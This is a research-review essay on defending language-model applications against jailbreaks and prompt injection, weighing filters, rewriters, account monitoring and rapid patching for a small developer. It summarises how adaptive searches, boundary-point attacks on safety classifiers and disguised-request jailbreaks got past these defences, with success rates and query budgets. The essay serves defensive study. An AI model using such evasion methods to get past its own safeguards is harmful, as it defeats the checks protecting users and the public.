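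Three of the four filters let the search succeed in at least 90% of cases on Gemini. PIGuard held it to 71%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work should be harder to get past, so it isn't clear that PIGuard is better at recognising attacks.

Spotlighting did make GPT-5 Mini more robust against an attacker with a budget of 800 queries, although the paper's summary says that prompting defences offered no improvement. It reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 test cases, without reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, and they are probably right, since they ran the search only once per case.

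The choice of model also mattered more than most of the defences. With no defence, the median successful search took 13 tries on Gemini and 58 on GPT-5 Mini. None of the defences raised Gemini's median above 46.

The remaining three defences did no better. StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model. Attacks succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with the 2% originally reported for fixed attacks on MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel checks whether a text stops a second model from repeating a secret key. The attacker got past this check and made the protected model do a different task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

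Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences because the attack was bound to fail against them in most cases. In these systems, the model decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. This is encouraging for defence against prompt injection, but a developer can't use the same idea against jailbreaks, because the untrusted text in a jailbreak is the user's request itself.

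### What the human attackers achieved

In the 29 AgentDojo cases that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program, so it exaggerates the difference in skill. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. But a public application does face a crowd, and once one person finds a working attack, others can copy it.

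The success rates for individual submissions are much harder to interpret because they partly reflect how people played the competition. Shorter attacks earned more points, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting trimmed versions. With MELON in place, the rate on a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%, though the filter is unlikely to have made the attacks work better. Each comparison also used only one test case.

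### Budgets and detector scores

One could object that few real attackers have these resources. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large amount of computation because they were testing whether the defences worked at all, not how hard they were to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure. That standard is sensible for a bank or a weapons laboratory, but the developer of a homework site may only need to know whether anyone would go to that much trouble.

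The search program also received the filters' confidence scores, which an attacker can use to see whether a blocked message came close to passing. An application has no reason to show these scores to its users. The attack's reliance on scores became a much weaker objection in February 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated attack that uses only whether a message was blocked. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) applies it to the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to the input classifier of GPT-5.

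Answers to questions about biological misuse were scored by how many specific technical details they contained. Excluding empty replies, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5% on Claude and from 0% to 75.6% on GPT-5. Basic further prompting raised the Claude score to 68%. The queries used to develop the attack cost about $330 for Claude and $210 for GPT-5.

The attack targets only the classifier. To get past the model's own refusals, Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak that a person had already found. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter account of the work, says that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop, which weakens the case for relying on refusal training to stop whatever the filter misses. The test on Claude was in November 2025, just before Anthropic's month-long trial of a classifier system that includes a probe, so it probably doesn't show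 how well that probe would have resisted the attack.

The low price also understates how difficult the attack was. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed countermeasures. Most importantly, the attack took about 660,000 queries on Claude and 800,000 on GPT-5, from accounts the companies had exempted from bans. Davies and colleagues accept that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned.

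### Watching accounts

AISI concludes that defenders should look for suspicious patterns across many messages, because improving a filter that judges each message separately may not be enough. This is one of the few recommendations in this area that suit a developer particularly well, because the homework site can tell its pupils apart. The provider may see all the site's traffic as coming from one customer unless the developer passes on user identifiers.

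A simple calculation shows why closing accounts can be so effective. Suppose that each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, that nearly every failed attempt triggers the filter, that the site closes an account after $B$ blocked messages, and that a new account costs the attacker $A$. The average cost of one success is then roughly

$$\frac{c + A/B}{p}$$

As an invented example, suppose each attempt costs the attacker 1 cent ($c$) and succeeds 2% of the time ($p$). If the site never closes accounts, a success costs 50 cents. If it closes them after 20 blocked messages and a new one costs $5 in money and trouble, a success costs about $13. Improving the filter enough to halve $p$, without closing accounts, would only raise the cost from 50 cents to $1. The price of a new account can therefore matter more than the quality of the filter. A site that lets anyone sign up in seconds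 gets little benefit from closing accounts.

The limit of 20 also has to be safe for pupils. A pupil who asks 300 questions a year and has 2% of them wrongly blocked would have about six blocked messages. The chance of reaching 20 would be around one in 200,000 if the mistakes were independent, but they aren't, and a pupil writing a project on the history of explosives could reach the limit in an afternoon. So a person should review the messages before the site closes an account.

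Account monitoring works best against attacks that need a lot of feedback. An attacker who succeeds within a few tries won't reach the limit, and neither will one who first practises on their own copy of an open guard model. On Gemini, half the successful searches against Spotlighting took 14 tries or fewer.

### How many hours does an attack take?

For human attackers, time is a more useful measure than the number of queries. Cunningham and colleagues recorded how long paid testers took to break each version of Anthropic's classifiers. Against the oldest version, testers found four universal jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. By the testers' own reports, these took an average of 27 hours to find. Against a version that checked replies together with requests, they found only one such jailbreak, which took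 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final system, which includes a probe. They found no such jailbreak, although one tester found a less complete universal jailbreak after 30 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside this programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two text classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. The hours needed therefore depend a great deal on who is attacking, and the most skilled people may need fewer than 1,736.

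Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two of the jailbreaks broke up the request and disguised the reply. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first and 49% under the second. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the first jailbreak removed most of the ability the attacker wanted to use. The large difference between the two suggests that someone could design a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

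AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak.

Both of those figures are for biological misuse, where companies have invested the most. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer worried about fraud or harassment therefore can't rely on the biology figures.

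A more capable model doesn't solve the problem either. AISI found almost no relationship between models' scores on difficult science questions and their resistance to attack. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI warns that a capable model may even be easier to attack if the model monitoring it is much weaker, as small guard models often are.

### What is the delay worth?

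AISI argues that delaying attackers is useful when a provider has one of the strongest models, because it can take months or years for other models to appear with the same dangerous abilities but without the safeguards. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

A developer has less to gain in this way, because someone who only wants the information can go elsewhere. FAR.AI estimated that two leading hosted models cost less than $300 each to jailbreak. Once the homework site costs more than that to jailbreak, strengthening it further will do little to keep the information from that person.

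The extra protection still helps against people who target this particular site, such as a pupil showing off to friends or someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot, because few of them will spend seven hours trying. Modest defences can therefore stop most of the misuse a small developer is likely to face, even though all of them would fail Nasr and colleagues' standard. Nasr and colleagues also say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

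### Does it help to keep the defence secret or make it random?

MELON is a rare case where the effect of keeping a defence secret has been measured. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON, and 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave it full details of the method. Secrecy therefore prevented about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The rest succeeded because the search happened to find instructions that the model followed during its normal run but not during MELON's second one. The human participants also didn't know which defences they might be facing, and they still beat every challenge.

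Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows a system's design and lacks only the key. A developer can replace a leaked password in a minute, but may need months to replace a leaked design. A self-reminder copied from a well-known paper is hardly secret. Developers may as well keep quiet about a defence, since doing so has no downside, but they should measure its robustness as if the attacker knew about it.

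Randomness can make a defence unpredictable even when its design is public, which makes attacks harder to improve. An attacker comparing two versions of an attack needs to try each only once against a fixed filter, but many times against a random one. Reliably distinguishing a version that passes 50% of the time from one that passes 60% of the time would take almost 400 tries of each. However, randomness also makes it easier to succeed by repeating an attack, so the attacker may not need a version that works every time. If a prompt gets through on only 5% of attempts, sending it 50 times gives about a 92% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

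SmoothLLM, the best-known randomised defence, randomly edits copies of the message. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, ran four attacks that revise their prompts, including PAIR, against the hosted model GPT-4o-mini. SmoothLLM lowered the attacks' average success rate only from 68% to 57%. The effect of randomness on a strong classifier is less clear. Davies and colleagues assume that the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, and they list highly random filters among the cases they didn't test. A random filter that closed accounts after repeated blocks might work well, because the attacker could no longer make as many repeated attempts as the attack needs.

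### A defence that learns during the attack

Most defences stay the same while the attacker improves. Kaneko and colleagues' own defence changes too. It uses a small rewriting model, which edits each message before the protected model receives it:

1. Before deployment, the rewriter learns to turn disguised requests back into plain ones.
2. Reinforcement learning then rewards rewrites that lead to refusals of harmful requests and good answers to harmless ones.
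3. In use, whenever the protected model refuses a message, the software treats that message as harmful and updates the rewriter to make such refusals more likely.

The updates are meant to ensure that the attacker's next revision fails too. In the third step, the rewriter maximises

$$S(y, y_d) - \alpha \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

where $S$ measures how similar the reply $y$ is to a standard refusal $y_d$, $\theta$ stands for the rewriter's current weights and $\theta_0$ for its weights before deployment. The second term keeps the rewriter from drifting too far.

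A long attack sends hundreds of similar messages, which could push the rewriter too far in one direction. The software therefore splits each update into a part that points the same way as recent updates, $g_\parallel$, and a part at right angles to them, $g_\perp$. It applies

$$g' = \lambda g_\parallel + g_\perp$$

with $\lambda$ at 0.01. If an update is $(3, 4)$ and recent ones have all pointed along the first axis, the rewriter changes by only $(0.03, 4)$. Kaneko and colleagues found that this damping contributed more than any of the other safeguards they tried removing.

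They ran the attacks directly against each defended system. These are average attack success rates, with Llama Guard as the judge, over four attacks on GPT-4o-mini and five on the other models:

| Protected model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Backtranslation | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 57% | 53% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84% | 67% | 61% | 54% | 35% |
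| Llama 3 70B | 94% | 73% | 63% | 55% | 32% |

On the hosted model, letting the defence learn during the attack raised its success rate from 37% to 59%. The defence is black-box, but the developer has to train and run the rewriter. Answers to harmless questions moved slightly closer to the reference answers, whereas SmoothLLM and backtranslation moved them further away. However, this measure doesn't count false refusals.

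These attacks were adaptive but limited to a few tries. PAIR had 20 and TAP at most 40, compared with 800 for Nasr and colleagues' search. None of these attacks was designed for a defence that learns. The rewriter is also updated only on messages that the model refuses, so a jailbreak that works the first time doesn't lead to an update.

Learning from refusals carries a risk for harmless users too. If the model wrongly refuses a pupil's question about poisons in a detective novel, the software treats the question as harmful and makes similar refusals more likely. Someone could deliberately cause such refusals by sending many borderline questions until the site started refusing other pupils. Kaneko and colleagues reduce the danger by retraining the rewriter on earlier examples as it learns, but didn't test this against deliberate attempts to mislead the rewriter. A separate rewriter for each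 account would prevent one user from affecting another, but would cost much more.

### Patching the filter after an attack

A developer can also wait for a jailbreak to succeed and then block others like it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this after people broke defences such as Circuit Breakers within hours of release. The method uses a language model to write many variations on an observed jailbreak, aimed at different harmful requests, and then trains a filter for incoming messages on these variations.

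Peng and colleagues tested five ways of using example jailbreaks to defend three models, including GPT-4o, against six types of jailbreak. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 2 as a filter worked best. After training on one example of each type, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for variants not included in the training. One variant used Morse code where the original had used a simpler cipher. They set the filter's threshold so that it would block no more ordinary requests than before.

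The generated variations were essential. With one real example of each type and no variations, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With 1,000 variations per type, it was about 1.3%. A developer can do all of this for a hosted model because it changes only the filter.

The variants came from the researchers, though, not from attackers who had studied the updated filter. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the method works may design attacks around it. The result is good evidence that a filter can quickly catch up with known jailbreaks and their close variants, but weak evidence about what happens once attackers respond. An attacker facing a patched filter can run Nasr and colleagues' loop again, and the developer then has to notice the new attack before patching it.

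The hardest part may be noticing that a jailbreak has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, for example with a review too slow to run during the conversation. A provider with millions of users will probably see a new jailbreak early. The homework site might see only one a year, so it would do better to train its filter on published examples.

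The approach also lets the first few attacks succeed. This is tolerable if they produce an essay that the pupil should have written, but much less so if one answer could help someone make a weapon. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate for attacks of the more dangerous kind. A developer could reasonably use it to block cheating and rude language, and run a stricter filter from the start for the few subjects where a single answer could do serious harm.
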